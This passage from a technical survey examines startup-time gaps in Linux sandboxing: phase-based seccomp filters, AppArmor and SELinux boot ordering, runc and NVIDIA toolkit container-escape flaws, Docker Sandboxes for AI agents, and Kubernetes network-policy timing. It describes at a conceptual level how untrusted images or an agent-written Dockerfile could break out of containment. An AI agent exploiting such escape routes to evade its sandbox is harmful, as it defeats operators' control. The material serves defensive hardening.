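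They also checked the filters against 1,726 variants of published attack code, counting a variant as blocked if the filters denied at least one system call it needed. The share blocked rose from 63 to 85 percent for Apache, but only from 72 to 78 percent for Bind. Attacks that read or changed files were blocked less often, because servers use files in both phases.

Rajagopalan and colleagues later tried to remove the manual step. They find the start of the serving phase automatically by looking for the loop in which each thread spends most of its time. They treat each thread separately because a server such as Memcached uses different threads for client requests and maintenance, and an unfiltered thread could make calls that are blocked in the others. Their method works without source code and allows on average 8.33 percent more system calls than the 2020 method. It also covers libraries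 that a server loads while running, which the earlier method ignored. Apache's encryption module, for example, may need 14 additional calls, and a filter that blocked them could break the server.

*PhaseSeed* (Palit, Ghavamnia and Polychronakis, 2025) runs a program's initialization phase, then analyses only the code that remains in use afterwards. The analysis is more precise because it can use the functions the program has set up under a given configuration. The resulting filters block nine more security-critical system calls across the tested servers.

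All three methods install ordinary seccomp filters, which can only become stricter, so during startup they must also allow any system call that the program needs while serving. Jia and colleagues modified the kernel so that a filter could track the current phase and apply a separate list of system calls to each. This cut the system calls available in early phases by up to 55.4 percent compared with ordinary seccomp, but the kernel's developers did not adopt the change.

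SysComb, built by Rossi and colleagues, gets a similar effect on an unmodified kernel. It uses eBPF, which loads small, verified programs into the kernel, to detect when a thread reaches a marked point and switch its filter. Rossi and colleagues divided the runs of nine servers into startup, listening, serving and cleanup phases, and compared per-phase filters with a single filter for the whole run. When each phase could have its own list, the number of permitted system calls fell on average by 35 percent during startup, 48 percent while listening and 22 percent while serving. When the lists could only tighten from one phase to the next, as in seccomp, the reductions were zero during startup, 12 percent while listening and 21 percent while serving. Malicious requests reach a server in its serving phase, where being able to loosen the filter removes almost no additional calls.

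The narrower filters have drawbacks. Rossi and colleagues built theirs by recording the servers' test suites, which covered 79.3 percent of the code on average, so an untested but legitimate operation might fail. SysComb requires root to load and starts monitoring at the application's entry point, after the system has loaded the program and its libraries. The filter therefore doesn't have to allow the calls used for loading, but those calls run before the filter takes effect. Minijail, a sandboxing tool from the ChromiumOS project, makes the same tradeoff. This tradeoff is reasonable when the loading code is trustworthy, but much less so when an agent has just downloaded one of the libraries.

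Agent commands also do not divide into phases as neatly as a server's run does. A shell needs exec throughout, so the most valuable restriction in the server studies would often be unavailable. Wang and Zheng instead place the boundary between tasks. Installing packages requires network access and permission to write files, but the tests run afterward should not keep either. Sandlock can cut off the network when it detects the exec that starts the tests. A harness that wraps each command separately can give the tests narrower rules.

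### Chromium's unsandboxed warm-up on macOS

Chromium's developers faced the same problem on macOS and solved it by changing which code loads first. In the old design, each child process ran a warm-up routine before its sandbox took effect. The routine called Apple's system frameworks, which opened files and connections to system services. The developers used a warm-up because they did not know how to determine which resources the frameworks needed, and those resources changed with each macOS release.

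*Mac Sandbox V2 Design Doc*, by kerrnel and rsesek, describes the replacement, which starts each child process from a very small helper program. The browser sends the helper a sandbox profile through a pipe. The helper applies the profile and only then loads the large library that contains most of Chromium's code. That library then loads the system frameworks.

Moving the sandbox call to the top of the program would still have let some framework code run unsandboxed. Many frameworks contain static initializers, code that runs when the framework loads, before the program's main function begins. Some initializers open files or service connections and keep them open. The helper links only the basic system library and the small amount of code needed for the sandbox, so the frameworks and their initializers load with the profile already in force.

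The change replaced a security risk with a compatibility risk, since a macOS update might make a framework request something the profile denies. But the developers can now list what each process may reach and check the list against every new release. The profile still has to allow whatever the frameworks need while loading, and a process may keep some of that access long after startup. By January 2025, Chromium used the new design for every process type except the one that handles graphics hardware.

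## Labels assigned when a program starts: AppArmor and SELinux

With seccomp or Landlock, a process or its launcher has to make the right calls at the right time. AppArmor and SELinux instead enforce a policy that an administrator loads into the kernel, and the program needs no code to support it. The kernel decides which part of the policy applies to a process mainly at exec, so the policy has to be loaded before the program starts. This is hardest to arrange during boot, when dozens of programs start within seconds.

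### How exec selects a profile or label

An AppArmor profile usually names a program by its path and lists the files, network access and privileges the program may use. Arch Linux's *APPARMOR(7)* manual page describes binding rules to programs rather than users as AppArmor's unique feature. The apparmor_parser tool loads each profile into the kernel. When an unconfined process calls exec, the kernel looks for a loaded profile that matches the new program. If it finds none, the exec still succeeds and the program runs unconfined. When a confined process calls exec, its current profile determines whether the new program keeps that profile, gets another or runs without one.

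SELinux puts a label on every process, file and socket, and its policy sets what processes with one label may do to objects with another. The most important part of a process's label is its domain. At exec, the kernel checks the process's current domain and the program file's label, and a policy rule can move the process to a new domain. If no rule applies, the process keeps its current domain. A running process can also request a new label for itself, if the policy permits it, although Red Hat's *The Role of Policy in the Boot Process*, written for an older release, calls exec the only way into a domain.

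### Why AppArmor leaves running processes unconfined

If an administrator loads an AppArmor profile for a program that is already running unconfined, the running copy stays unconfined until someone restarts it. AppArmor's *Frequently Asked Questions* attributes this to how the kernel handles credentials, its record of a process's identity and privileges. AppArmor cannot attach a new profile to an unconfined process's credentials while it is running.

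Seth Arnold, an AppArmor developer, gave another reason in reply to the bug report *AppArmor profile shows not confined* (Kazi, 2020). Arnold's example was sed, a text-editing utility that may have a dozen copies running at once. An administrator may have started one copy, which should be unconfined. The script that launches Firefox may have started another, which might need a special profile nested inside the script's own. The right profile for each copy depends on the chain of programs that started it. If the policy was not loaded while that chain ran, the information needed to choose a profile no longer exists.

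Arnold's argument is strongest for utilities that many programs share. For a web server that always runs under one profile, the path would be enough to choose that profile, and the limit on credentials is the only obstacle.

Kazi's report also shows that an administrator can easily miss the problem. After Kazi disabled and re-enabled AppArmor on a machine running the Apache web server, a script that the Apache profile had been blocking began to work. AppArmor listed the profile as loaded and enforced, but seven Apache processes were running unconfined. The denials returned only after Kazi restarted Apache. AppArmor's status command also fails to report unconfined copies of a program if the profile uses a wildcard to specify that program.

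### Replacing a profile and removing it

An administrator can change the rules on a process that already has a profile by loading a new version of that profile into the kernel. Editing the profile's file on disk has no effect until someone loads it. The kernel uses the new version for every later access decision, without a restart. The process keeps access to any files it had already opened, so AppArmor's FAQ still recommends restarting the program as the most secure option.

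Removing a profile and then loading it again may look like the same operation, but the removal leaves every process that was using the profile unconfined. When the profile returns, those processes are in the same position as programs that started before it first loaded, and AppArmor cannot attach it to them. Even if the profile is missing for only a fraction of a second, the processes stay unconfined for the rest of their lives.

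### Ubuntu services that started before their profiles

In Ubuntu 12.04, a service could start before the profile meant to confine it had loaded. Spenneberg, in *AppArmor two-stage policy load is undocumented*, describes an administrator who writes a profile for vsftpd, a file-transfer server, and reboots. Vsftpd starts before the profile loads, so it runs unconfined.

John Johansen, an AppArmor developer, replied that Ubuntu had chosen this order because loading every profile early might slow the boot. Ubuntu loaded a few profiles early, some of them before the network came up, and the full set later. A service's startup job could also load its profile before starting the service. Administrators could add their profiles to the early group, but this option was undocumented.

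Ubuntu closed the bug on 12 April 2012 by describing the two stages in AppArmor's manual page. Administrators who read the page could now close the gap, but new profiles still loaded late by default.

A later report by Strandboge, *Comment 0 for bug 1305108*, proposed changing the startup order. By then the loading process had four parts, and Strandboge listed several ways programs could start before their profiles loaded. For example, a user might log in before the main set loaded, and the applications in that session could run unconfined. Developers had avoided loading everything in one startup job because the boot would have to wait for it. Strandboge argued that blocking the boot "is actually a feature", since it ensures that the policy is in place before anything starts. By then AppArmor could also load precompiled profiles, so the wait would be short. The proposed job would start as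 soon as the main file system was available and hold up the boot until it had loaded every profile. The proposal's tracking page on Launchpad, *please provide upstart job for apparmor*, records a fix released for Ubuntu 14.10.

Other distributions had the same problem. Sieweck (2013) reported in *Systemd services and apparmor don't work together* that the printing and clock services on Arch Linux started before the AppArmor service could confine them. Restarting them by hand applied their profiles.

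Most Linux distributions now boot with systemd, which starts and supervises services. Debian's *File: apparmor.service*, the systemd configuration for AppArmor, now loads profiles before a milestone that ordinary services wait for. The milestone has a "wants" dependency on this step rather than a "requires" dependency, so if loading fails, the boot continues and services may start unconfined.

Systemd and a few early services start before this step. To cover them, systemd can load a separate set of precompiled profiles at the beginning of the boot and then try to switch itself to a profile named systemd. It can switch itself because an unconfined process can request its own profile, even though AppArmor cannot impose one on it later. According to systemd's *apparmor setup*, systemd only logs any failure in these steps and continues to start.

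### Restarts that removed containers' profiles

A process that starts with the right profile can still lose it. LXD, a container manager, creates and loads AppArmor profiles for its containers, but it did not keep them in the directories where AppArmor's own service looked for profiles. Whenever that service restarted, it removed any loaded profile it did not find there, including LXD's.

Graber reported in *CVE-2017-6507* that installing a new version of the AppArmor package could restart the service, removing LXD's profiles and leaving all running LXD containers unconfined. This required no action from inside a container. The loss was most serious for privileged containers, because their root user is also root to the host's kernel and the profile blocks operations that could affect the host. A process cannot lose its seccomp filters this way, so those stayed in place.

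The same behaviour had previously removed profiles belonging to libvirt, which manages virtual machines. AppArmor's developers took the removal step out of the restart logic. They could have taught the service to recognise LXD's profiles too, but the next program that managed its own profiles would have had the same problem.

Restarting AppArmor under systemd could also remove confinement, because systemd restarts a service by stopping it and then starting it, and stopping AppArmor unloaded all the profiles. In 2014, Boltz warned in *AppArmor continuing to confine process after calling rcapparmor stop* that this left every running process unconfined, and recommended the reload command instead. According to a comment in Debian's configuration, systemd's developers refused to add an option to change this. AppArmor's developers therefore made the stop command do nothing in the configuration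 they supply to Debian and other distributions, so a restart now only reloads the profiles. An administrator who wants to unload them has to run a separate command.

In March 2026 the security company Qualys disclosed nine flaws in AppArmor's profile management that had been present since 2017. According to *CrackArmor* (Abbasi, 2026), the flaws let unprivileged local users bypass AppArmor's protections and become root on systems that had not installed a kernel update.

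### SELinux during boot

SELinux also starts without a policy, but it labels processes from the beginning. The kernel has a small built-in set of labels, called initial SIDs (security identifiers), to use until a policy is available. The first process gets the one named "kernel". This label is only a placeholder, because the kernel isn't enforcing any SELinux rules yet.

According to Red Hat, the first process then runs init, the program that starts the rest of the system. Init checks that the kernel supports SELinux and that the machine's settings enable it, then finds and loads the chosen policy. The kernel now gives each initial SID the full label that the policy assigns to it. Processes that started earlier therefore come under the policy as soon as it loads, whereas AppArmor would leave them unconfined. But all processes with the same initial SID get the same label, even if they do different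 jobs.

Init executes its program file a second time to get its own label. The process and the program stay the same, but the exec lets the kernel apply a rule that moves init from the kernel's domain into init's own. In the release that Red Hat describes, the default policy had no such rule and left init in an unconfined domain. The extra exec was meant for stricter policies. Android's source code describes the same sequence, in which init starts in the kernel's domain, loads the policy, corrects the label on its program file and then executes itself.

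Systemd, the init system on most distributions, also used to re-execute itself to apply the SELinux policy. According to a comment in its code, requesting the new label directly would be better, and *selinux: use setcon() instead of reexec to apply selinux policy* made that change. Files that early programs create in /dev and /run do not yet have the labels the policy calls for, so systemd relabels the contents of both directories after loading the policy.

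systemd's source code treats failures at the two steps differently. If SELinux is set to enforce its rules and the first policy fails to load, systemd reports a fatal error. If the policy loads but systemd cannot work out or adopt its own label, it logs the error and continues. It then presumably keeps whatever label the policy gives the kernel, which usually allows a great deal. The first step fails closed and the second fails open.

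### A separate label for early processes

Init can switch from the kernel's label to another, but other programs that start before the policy loads may never switch. Many machines boot first into a small temporary file system, and a process started there can keep running after the main system starts. Until recently, such a process kept the same label as the kernel's own threads unless it executed itself again or requested a new label.

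In the Linux kernel patch *selinux: introduce an initial SID for early boot processes*, Mosnacek (2023) gives three reasons for labeling early boot processes separately from the kernel. First, the kernel needs wide permissions to work properly, so a policy author could not effectively restrict a process that shared its label and had survived from early boot by accident. Second, such a process is an additional target for attackers. Third, the shared label made it harder to restrict the kernel itself. It is good practice to limit which programs the kernel can launch, but a legitimate early process may need to launch different ones, so limits meant for the kernel could break that process.

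The third reason concerns overlayfs, a file system that layers one directory tree over another. SELinux records the label of the process that mounted an overlay and uses it to limit later operations on the overlay's files. If the process mounted the overlay before the policy loaded, that label is the kernel's, so a restriction meant for the kernel could block ordinary work on those files.

Mosnacek's patch adds an initial SID named "init". Any process that calls exec before the policy loads gets this label, while the kernel's threads keep "kernel". A policy can assign the two groups different domains if it declares that it supports the distinction. Otherwise, the kernel gives both groups the same domain as before, to avoid breaking existing systems. SELinux skips a permission check on sockets that have the kernel's initial SID, which used to include sockets from early programs. According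 to a comment in the June version of the patch, early programs lose this exemption only when the policy opts in.

That version broke logins on a machine Michael Ellerman was using to test a development kernel with Ubuntu 16.04. The machine rejected the root password every time. Older SELinux libraries checked the process's label to determine whether a policy had loaded, and treated SELinux as disabled if the label was "kernel". The new label made them treat SELinux as active on a machine with no policy. *selinux: revert SECINITSID_INIT support* (Moore, 2023) withdrew the change in August.

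Mosnacek's November version keeps the two labels separate inside the kernel but reports "kernel" for both until a policy loads. Moore, who maintains SELinux in the kernel, then submitted it for Linux 6.8 in *selinux/selinux-pr-20240105* (Moore, 2024). Moore expected the old behaviour to be a "non-issue" for most users because their policy loads early enough in the boot. The change helps those who load it relatively late. The interval before the policy loads is no shorter, and SELinux still does not restrict what a process does during it, but a policy can now restrict the process afterwards without also restricting the kernel.

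### When a Kubernetes node lacks the profile

When AppArmor matches profiles to programs by path, it cannot distinguish a program whose profile is missing from one that nobody meant to confine. Software that requests a profile by name can treat a missing profile as an error, as container runtimes do when they start a container.

*Restrict a Container's Access to Resources with AppArmor*, from the Kubernetes 1.36 documentation, describes three options for a pod: the runtime's default profile, a named profile that an administrator has loaded on the node (a machine in the cluster), or no AppArmor confinement. If a pod explicitly requests AppArmor, the kubelet, the program that starts pods on each node, checks that the node has AppArmor enabled. It rejects the pod if the named profile is not loaded.

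The refusal comes later in the documentation's worked example, which has output from 2016. The API server creates the pod, the scheduler assigns it to a node and the node downloads the container's image before an error appears because the profile does not exist. The pod stays in the "Pending" state while the kubelet tries again. Kubernetes fails closed in both accounts, because the container's program never runs.

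This makes a missing profile an availability problem. Kubernetes has no built-in way to load profiles onto nodes, and its scheduler doesn't track which node has which profile, so the same pod might start on one node and fail on another. Administrators can use separate tools to load every profile onto every node, or they can label the nodes that have a profile and configure the pod to run only on those.

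The refusal protects a container only when it starts. If someone later removes the profile from the node, AppArmor leaves the running container unconfined, as happened with the LXD containers. An administrator can detect this by reading the AppArmor label on the container's first process, the same check Kubernetes suggests for confirming that a profile took effect.

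## The interval in which a container is built

A container runtime applies several restrictions in sequence, nearly all before the user's program runs its first instruction, so the program has little or no startup window of its own. Most documented flaws in this interval are in the runtime's setup code, which uses the host's privileges to work on files that an attacker may control.

### Create, hooks and start

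The Open Container Initiative (OCI), an industry project that publishes container standards, specifies what a container runtime such as runc must do. Its *Runtime and Lifecycle* divides startup into two operations, create and start. During create, the runtime reads a configuration file and builds the environment it describes, but must not run the user's program. If the runtime cannot apply a setting, it must report an error and not create the container. During start, it runs the program. Editing the configuration file after create, even before start, has no effect on the container.

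The specification lets the runtime apply some process settings during either create or start. These include the AppArmor profile, the SELinux label and the capabilities (the separate powers into which Linux divides root's authority).

The configuration can also list hooks, which are programs that the runtime runs at set points. They might connect the container to a network, for example, and some security agents use them to learn about new containers. The Open Container Initiative's *config.md* defines these four, along with a cleanup hook and an older one that it discourages:

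| Hook | When it runs | Whose view of the system it has |
|---|---|---|
| createRuntime | During create, before the switch to the container's file tree | The runtime's |
| createContainer | During create, after createRuntime but still before the switch | The container's |
| startContainer | During start, before the user's program | The container's |
| poststart | During start, after the user's program has begun | The runtime's |

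According to the specification, the first two hooks can rely only on the container's mounts being in place. When they run, the runtime may not yet have applied resource limits or the AppArmor or SELinux label. A startContainer hook comes from the container's own file tree, so whoever supplied the container's files may also control that hook.

If a hook fails before the user's program starts, the runtime must stop the container, so these hooks fail closed. The runtime must also stop the container if a poststart hook fails, but by then the program is already running, so a tool that must act before the program runs cannot rely on poststart. runc's *Spec conformance* for the 1.4 series lists the rule on poststart failures as not yet implemented.

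Version 1.0 of the Open Container Initiative's runtime specification put the older prestart hook in the start operation, but runc ran it during create. *OCI Runtime Spec v1.1* (2023) changed the text to match runc.

### Why runc works inside the new container

Linux gives a container its separate view of the machine through namespaces, each covering one kind of resource, such as mounted file systems, process IDs or network interfaces. A process normally has to be inside a mount namespace to arrange that namespace's file tree, and it can install a seccomp filter only on itself. The runtime therefore starts a setup process that enters the new namespaces while it still has enough privilege to finish the setup. This process then calls exec and becomes the user's program.

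In runc, the setup process is another copy of runc. Although runc is written in Go, this process begins with a small piece of C code because some namespace operations work only in a single-threaded process. *package nsenter* (2026) explains that the C code runs before Go's own startup. According to runc's documentation, the code reads instructions from the parent through a pipe, joins any existing namespaces named in the configuration, and creates a child process in the new namespaces.

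The child then builds the file tree. It mounts file systems, creates the basic device files and uses the pivot_root system call to make the new tree its root directory. An absolute path such as /dev refers to the host's directory until that call and to the container's afterwards.

An old version of runc in Chromium's source repository requests the AppArmor profile and SELinux label after this work, and they take effect at exec. The setup process therefore does not run under the container's label, which would probably block some of its remaining work.

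runc has to install the seccomp filter before it drops its capabilities, unless no_new_privs is set, in which case it installs the filter as close to exec as possible. According to a comment in Debian's *setns_init_linux.go*, installing it late means that fewer system calls happen under the filter, so users need to allow fewer of them.

Debian's *standard_init_linux.go* shows how the create command ends. The setup process checks that the user's program exists, so a missing program causes an error during create rather than at start. It then closes a pipe to tell its parent that it is ready, and waits. In an older version in Chromium's repository, runc installed the late filter only after the start command ended this wait. A container could therefore remain in the created state for hours without that filter, but the only code in the waiting process was runc's.

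Some developers use the incomplete state on purpose. Chrome OS's *run_oci* runs extra hooks in the "small window of time" when the container's mounts are ready but the process has not yet switched to the new root. It runs them then because they can still attach host directories whose locations were unknown when the configuration was written, such as the user's encrypted home directory.

Anderson's argument requires trust in any code that runs before the checks apply, and an administrator may reasonably trust runc's code. But runc follows file names supplied by a container image, the packaged file tree from which a container starts. It also works in directories that other containers may be able to change, and it sometimes enters a container where untrusted programs are already running.

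### Setup processes that a container could reach

The command runc exec adds a process to a running container. In CVE-2016-9962, the new process became visible inside the container before runc had finished confining it. As GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Opencontainers/Runc package* explains, the container's main process could then attach to the new process through a debugging interface. If the main process ran as root, it could obtain the new process's open file descriptors, some of which might let it escape to the host.

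The fix blocked debugging of the setup process and closed runc's descriptor for its state directory before exec. Marking the descriptor to close at exec was not enough because, according to a comment in Chromium's copy, the kernel acted "in the wrong order" during exec. It allowed debugging of the process again before closing the marked descriptors.

CVE-2019-5736 was a vulnerability in how runc handled its own program file. According to its documentation, runc executes this file as the container's first process. A hostile process with root privileges inside the container could reach the host's copy of the file through the setup process and overwrite it. The next use of runc would run the attacker's code as root on the host. The attacker had to either supply the image or control a container that someone later entered with an exec command. The developers changed runc to run from a protected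 copy of itself before entering a container.

### Paths that changed before a mount

A bind mount makes an existing file or directory appear at a second location. Containers use bind mounts to attach volumes, which are directories that outlive one container or that several containers share. Before attaching a volume, runc checks that the destination lies inside the container's file tree.

In CVE-2021-30465, another container could change part of the destination path to a symbolic link after the check but before the mount. A harmless-looking configuration could then expose the host's file system to the container, according to Sarai's *CVE-2021-30465* (2021). The attacker had to be able to start several containers with particular volume settings. INCIBE's *CVE-2021-30465* (2021) rates the flaw 8.5 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale. The repaired version, 1.0.0-rc95, opened the destination,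 confirmed that the opened directory was inside the container, and mounted through that directory's file descriptor.

A similar but less severe race condition remained in runc until 2024. According to GitLab's list, two containers sharing a volume could cause runc to create empty files or directories anywhere on the host, but existing files kept their contents.

Three more flaws became public in November 2025. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, scored each 7.3 for runc itself and expected a much higher score for systems such as Docker or Kubernetes that accept requests over a network. Each flaw could allow a full escape from the container if an attacker could get a container started with a custom mount configuration. A Dockerfile, the list of instructions from which Docker builds an image, can contain such a configuration, so an agent that is allowed to write a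 Dockerfile and have it built on an unpatched host already meets this condition.

The first flaw, CVE-2025-31133, affected the step that hides sensitive files. The kernel presents information and settings as files in the /proc directory, and some of those settings affect the whole machine. To hide such a file, runc mounts the container's null device, an always-empty file, over it. If an attacker replaced the null device with a link, runc mounted the link's target instead and left it writable. If the null device was missing, runc ignored the error and left the sensitive file exposed. The repaired code checks that it is mounting the null device and treats a missing one as an error.

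CVE-2025-52565 was a similar error in setting up the container's console. An attacker could replace the terminal file that runc was about to mount, causing runc to mount a different file. Both errors happened after pivot_root, so they could not expose ordinary host files directly, but the container could still gain write access to machine-wide settings in /proc. The repaired versions of runc check the file they have opened before mounting it.

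Another flaw appeared in June 2026, again because runc relied on a name when it needed to refer to a particular directory. An image could supply a symbolic link in place of /dev. While preparing the container's devices, runc would follow the link and could delete host files with one particular name or create a fixed set of links in an existing host directory. No race was necessary, because the link could be there from the start. The flaw depended on runc doing this work before pivot_root, when the link could still lead to the host.

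Sarai (2026), in *CVE-2026-41579*, scored this flaw 3.3 because the attacker could not choose the file names or the link targets. Docker, which places a read-only layer over the image's /dev, was not vulnerable, but Podman and containerd, which also use runc, were. The fix changed the device setup code to work through file descriptors.

### Security labels that never reached the kernel

The last of the November 2025 flaws, CVE-2025-52881, affected the LSM label. To request an AppArmor profile or SELinux label, runc writes the name of that profile or label to a file in /proc. If an attacker redirects this write to another file, the write may succeed even though the kernel never receives the request. The user's program then starts without its intended label.

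Earlier changes had fixed parts of this problem. According to GitLab, runc through 1.0.0-rc8 let a malicious image mount something over /proc and avoid its AppArmor profile. In CVE-2019-19921, runc could write the label to a dummy file. The developers responded by making runc check that it was writing to a real /proc file. In 2023, they stopped images from replacing /proc with a symbolic link, which could also bypass AppArmor under certain mount settings.

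The check confirmed only that a write reached a genuine /proc file, so it missed the 2025 flaw, which redirected the write to the wrong /proc file. The same weakness could redirect other writes to machine-wide kernel settings. Sarai had publicly discussed this possibility and was working on a broader fix before others reported the flaw. The developers then audited every write operation in runc and found no others that were dangerous in this way.

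The AppArmor profile was loaded on the machine, so Kubernetes' check for a missing profile would not have caught the problem. The failure came later, when runc tried to attach the profile to the process. Only a check of the running process's label would have revealed the failure.

### A directory left open on the host

Runc needs access to some host directories while it builds a container, but the user's program must not inherit that access. In CVE-2024-21626, runc left file descriptors open too long, so a new container process could end up with a working directory on the host. Docker's security announcements explain that running a malicious image was enough to trigger the flaw, without unusual configuration. An attacker who could choose a container's working directory could also exploit it.

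OSV's *CVE-2024-21626* (2024) gives the vulnerability a severity score of 8.6. Version 1.1.12 of runc closes leftover file descriptors before exec and verifies that the working directory is inside the container. Sarai (2024), in *runc*, also added hardening against similar leaks.

### NVIDIA's container toolkit

To use a graphics processor, a container needs device files and driver libraries from the host. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit adds them during container creation, and many AI workloads therefore depend on it. The toolkit does privileged work on an untrusted file tree, much as runc does.

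NVD's *CVE-2024-0132 Detail* describes a TOCTOU race in NVIDIA Container Toolkit versions through 1.16.1. In the default configuration, a specially crafted image could access the host's file system. The Hacker News' *incomplete patch in nvidia toolkit* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 9.0 and says that NVIDIA released a fix in September 2024, which Trend Micro later found incomplete. According to iThome's *容器逃逸*, Wiz, which reported the original flaw, also found gaps in the fix and worked with NVIDIA on a more complete one.

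The remaining flaw has its own identifier, CVE-2025-23359, and a severity score of 8.3. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025) lists versions before 1.17.4 as vulnerable. For several months, an administrator who had installed the September update could still have been exposed to the same kind of race.

Neither flaw affected containers that used the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way of describing the files and mounts a device needs. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23359* says that Red Hat's own containers with the toolkit use CDI. But Docker's announcements list a different critical flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, that did affect CDI mode. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes a later TOCTOU race in the toolkit, present through version 1.19.0 and fixed in 1.19.1.

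### Docker Sandboxes

In September 2026, Docker fixed two flaws in Docker Sandboxes, a product for isolating AI agents. One, CVE-2026-79994, occurred when the product relayed a connection from the sandbox to a local socket on the host. According to CESNET's *Docker opravuje kritickou a vysoce závažnou zranitelnost v produktu Docker Sandboxes*, someone could replace a directory in the socket's path with a symbolic link between the check and the connection. The sandbox could then reach host services outside its shared workspace. CESNET rates the flaw's severity at 8.7.

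The other flaw, CVE-2026-77179, affected only macOS and scored 9.4. The file-sharing server on the host followed symbolic links out of the workspace. Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that version 0.42.0 fixed both flaws. Users who could not update were advised to let the agent work on a clone of their files and to avoid adding writable host directories.

Running these sandboxes as virtual machines did not prevent either flaw, because the software connecting each sandbox to its host still acted on the host using paths that the sandbox could change.

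Docker Sandboxes was also supposed to block outgoing ICMP, the protocol that the ping command uses, but NVD's *CVE-2026-12539 Detail* explains that it applied the block only when it first created a network. If Docker's background service restarted, it rebuilt the network from disk without the block, and a sandbox that survived the restart could send ICMP messages to any host.

### Opening a file once and keeping it

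The general fix for path races is for a program to open the file or directory first, then check it and operate on it through its file descriptor rather than the path. If another process then changes the path, the descriptor still refers to the object that the program checked.

The initial opening also has to be safe. Linux 5.6 added the openat2 system call, which lets a program require that a whole path stay beneath a given directory. The kernel enforces this as it follows each part of the path, including symbolic links, so the program does not have to check the path in a separate step before opening it.

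The older mount call takes path names, so mounting needed a replacement that works with descriptors. Since Linux 5.2, a program has been able to prepare a mount that is not yet visible anywhere, hold it by descriptor, and attach it to a directory it also holds by descriptor. A runtime can use these calls to make a private copy of /proc for its own writes, and the container's configuration cannot mount anything over that copy.

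A descriptor keeps pointing to the same object, but that object may be the wrong one from the start, so the repair for masked files also had to verify the null device. Developers must also convert every operation that uses a name to use a descriptor instead. The November 2025 release contained more than 20 patches, yet the device setup behind the June 2026 flaw still used names.

The new method prevented some legitimate containers from starting on busy systems. When another process moves a file or changes a mount during certain openat2 lookups, the kernel returns an error because it cannot verify that the path stayed within bounds. Runc retried up to 32 times and then refused to start the container. It limited retries because an attacker might otherwise keep it waiting forever. Sarai put the worst-case failure rate at about 3 percent, based on a laptop renaming files constantly on all 16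 processor cores. The final release allowed more retries and added a time limit. With these changes, Sarai ran more than 50,000 tests without seeing the error.

runc's stricter mount code also rejected some previously accepted links to nonexistent paths. Sarai restored support for them after several vendors reported problems. Later that month, Ubuntu issued *USN-7851-2* (2025) to fix regressions from its own runc security update. Administrators who delay such updates to avoid outages leave their systems vulnerable to the escapes for longer.

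### User namespaces

A user namespace can limit the damage from a flaw in the runtime by mapping root inside the container to an unprivileged user on the host. Files in /proc use normal Unix permissions, so the container's root user cannot change machine-wide settings there even if runc mounts one of those files by mistake. Sarai lists user namespaces as a mitigation for the masked-file and console flaws of November 2025, provided the mapping excludes the host's root user.

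The default LSM rules gave less consistent protection. Docker's usual AppArmor profile blocked the masked-file attack but not the console attack, while the default SELinux policy did the reverse. An attacker could also remove the LSM protection altogether by combining either attack with the label flaw.

In the label flaw, runc makes the misdirected write, usually with root privileges on the host, so mapping only the container's users does little to limit it. Sarai recommends rootless containers, in which runc also runs without host root privileges, so the kernel refuses most dangerous writes. For the 2021 mount race, Docker's *CVE-2021-30465* says that user namespaces and LSMs restrict the damage but do not fully block the attack. For the 2026 device flaw, user namespace mapping would usually limit runc's changes to directories that any user on the host can write to.

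File ownership made user namespaces inconvenient for a long time. If a container's root user is an ordinary user on the host, files owned by the host's root appear to have the wrong owner inside the container, so administrators had to change the ownership of entire directory trees. Linux 5.12 introduced mounts that translate ownership automatically, and version 1.1 of the OCI specification added support for them. Higher-level software still has to handle the container's root file tree separately.

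The developers of LXC, another container system, regard containers without user namespaces as fundamentally insecure. Sarai reports that LXC seems to have bugs similar to runc's, but its developers do not count such escapes as security flaws under this policy. According to CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), the OCI and the Open Source Security Foundation are working on standard secure defaults for runtimes, so that protection depends less on each administrator's choices.

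## Network rules that arrive after a pod starts

A container runtime can finish nearly all its work before the user's program runs, but a separate network plugin enforces the cluster's network rules on each node. The plugin must detect the pod, determine which rules apply to it and load them into that node's kernel. If the pod's containers start before the plugin finishes, they temporarily have the wrong network access.

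### From a policy to a packet filter

In Kubernetes, an administrator writes network rules in an object called a NetworkPolicy and submits it to the API server. The policy selects pods by their labels (tags such as "role: db") and lists the connections those pods may make or accept. A pod can connect to anything if no policy selects it. Once a policy selects the pod for outgoing traffic, the pod can make only the outgoing connections that a policy lists, and incoming traffic works the same way. If several policies select a pod, it may use any connection that at least one of them allows.

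Creating the policy object does not block traffic by itself, and it has no effect in a cluster whose network plugin ignores policies. AWS re:Post's *Troubleshooting Kubernetes network policies* describes how one plugin, Amazon's VPC CNI, enforces policies in EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. A controller watches for new policies, finds the pods that match their labels and converts the labels into IP addresses. It writes the result to a second object, the PolicyEndpoint. An agent on each node reads that object, attaches an eBPF program to the pod's network interface and fills tables in the kernel with the permitted addresses, protocols and ports. The program then passes or drops each packet.

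A failure partway along this path can be hard to notice. AWS re:Post's *AWS VPC CNI* describes a customer whose policies had no effect because the PolicyEndpoint did not exist, apparently due to a conflict with Kyverno, a separate policy tool. The customer's NetworkPolicy objects presumably looked normal.

### What Kubernetes promises

Kubernetes allows pods to start unprotected only until the plugin has handled a new policy. After that, the plugin must isolate every new pod the policy affects before the pod starts, so that filtering applies from "the very first instant" that any container runs, including the init containers that run before the main ones. With a plugin that meets this requirement, each new policy creates only one period in which pods can start unprotected.

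The network plugin may isolate a new pod before it allows the permitted connections, leaving the pod briefly without a network. The new pod may also be able to reach one pod immediately but another, on a different node, only a few seconds later. Kubernetes suggests using an init container to wait until the necessary destinations are reachable, but it suggests no comparable check for a pod that can reach destinations it shouldn't.

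The API does not show when a plugin has finished handling a policy, so an administrator who creates a policy and then a pod cannot confirm through the API that the rules were ready before the pod started. A script that pauses for ten seconds between the two steps may not wait long enough.

Once a pod is isolated in one direction, further policies can only add permitted connections, so a late one leaves the pod with too little access. The dangerous delay is in the first policy that isolates the pod. To reduce this risk, an administrator can create a policy that denies all traffic for a whole namespace (a named division of a Kubernetes cluster) long before any untrusted pod runs there. If the network plugin behaves as Kubernetes specifies, new pods in that namespace then start isolated, and later policies open only the connections each pod needs.

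### Amazon's standard mode

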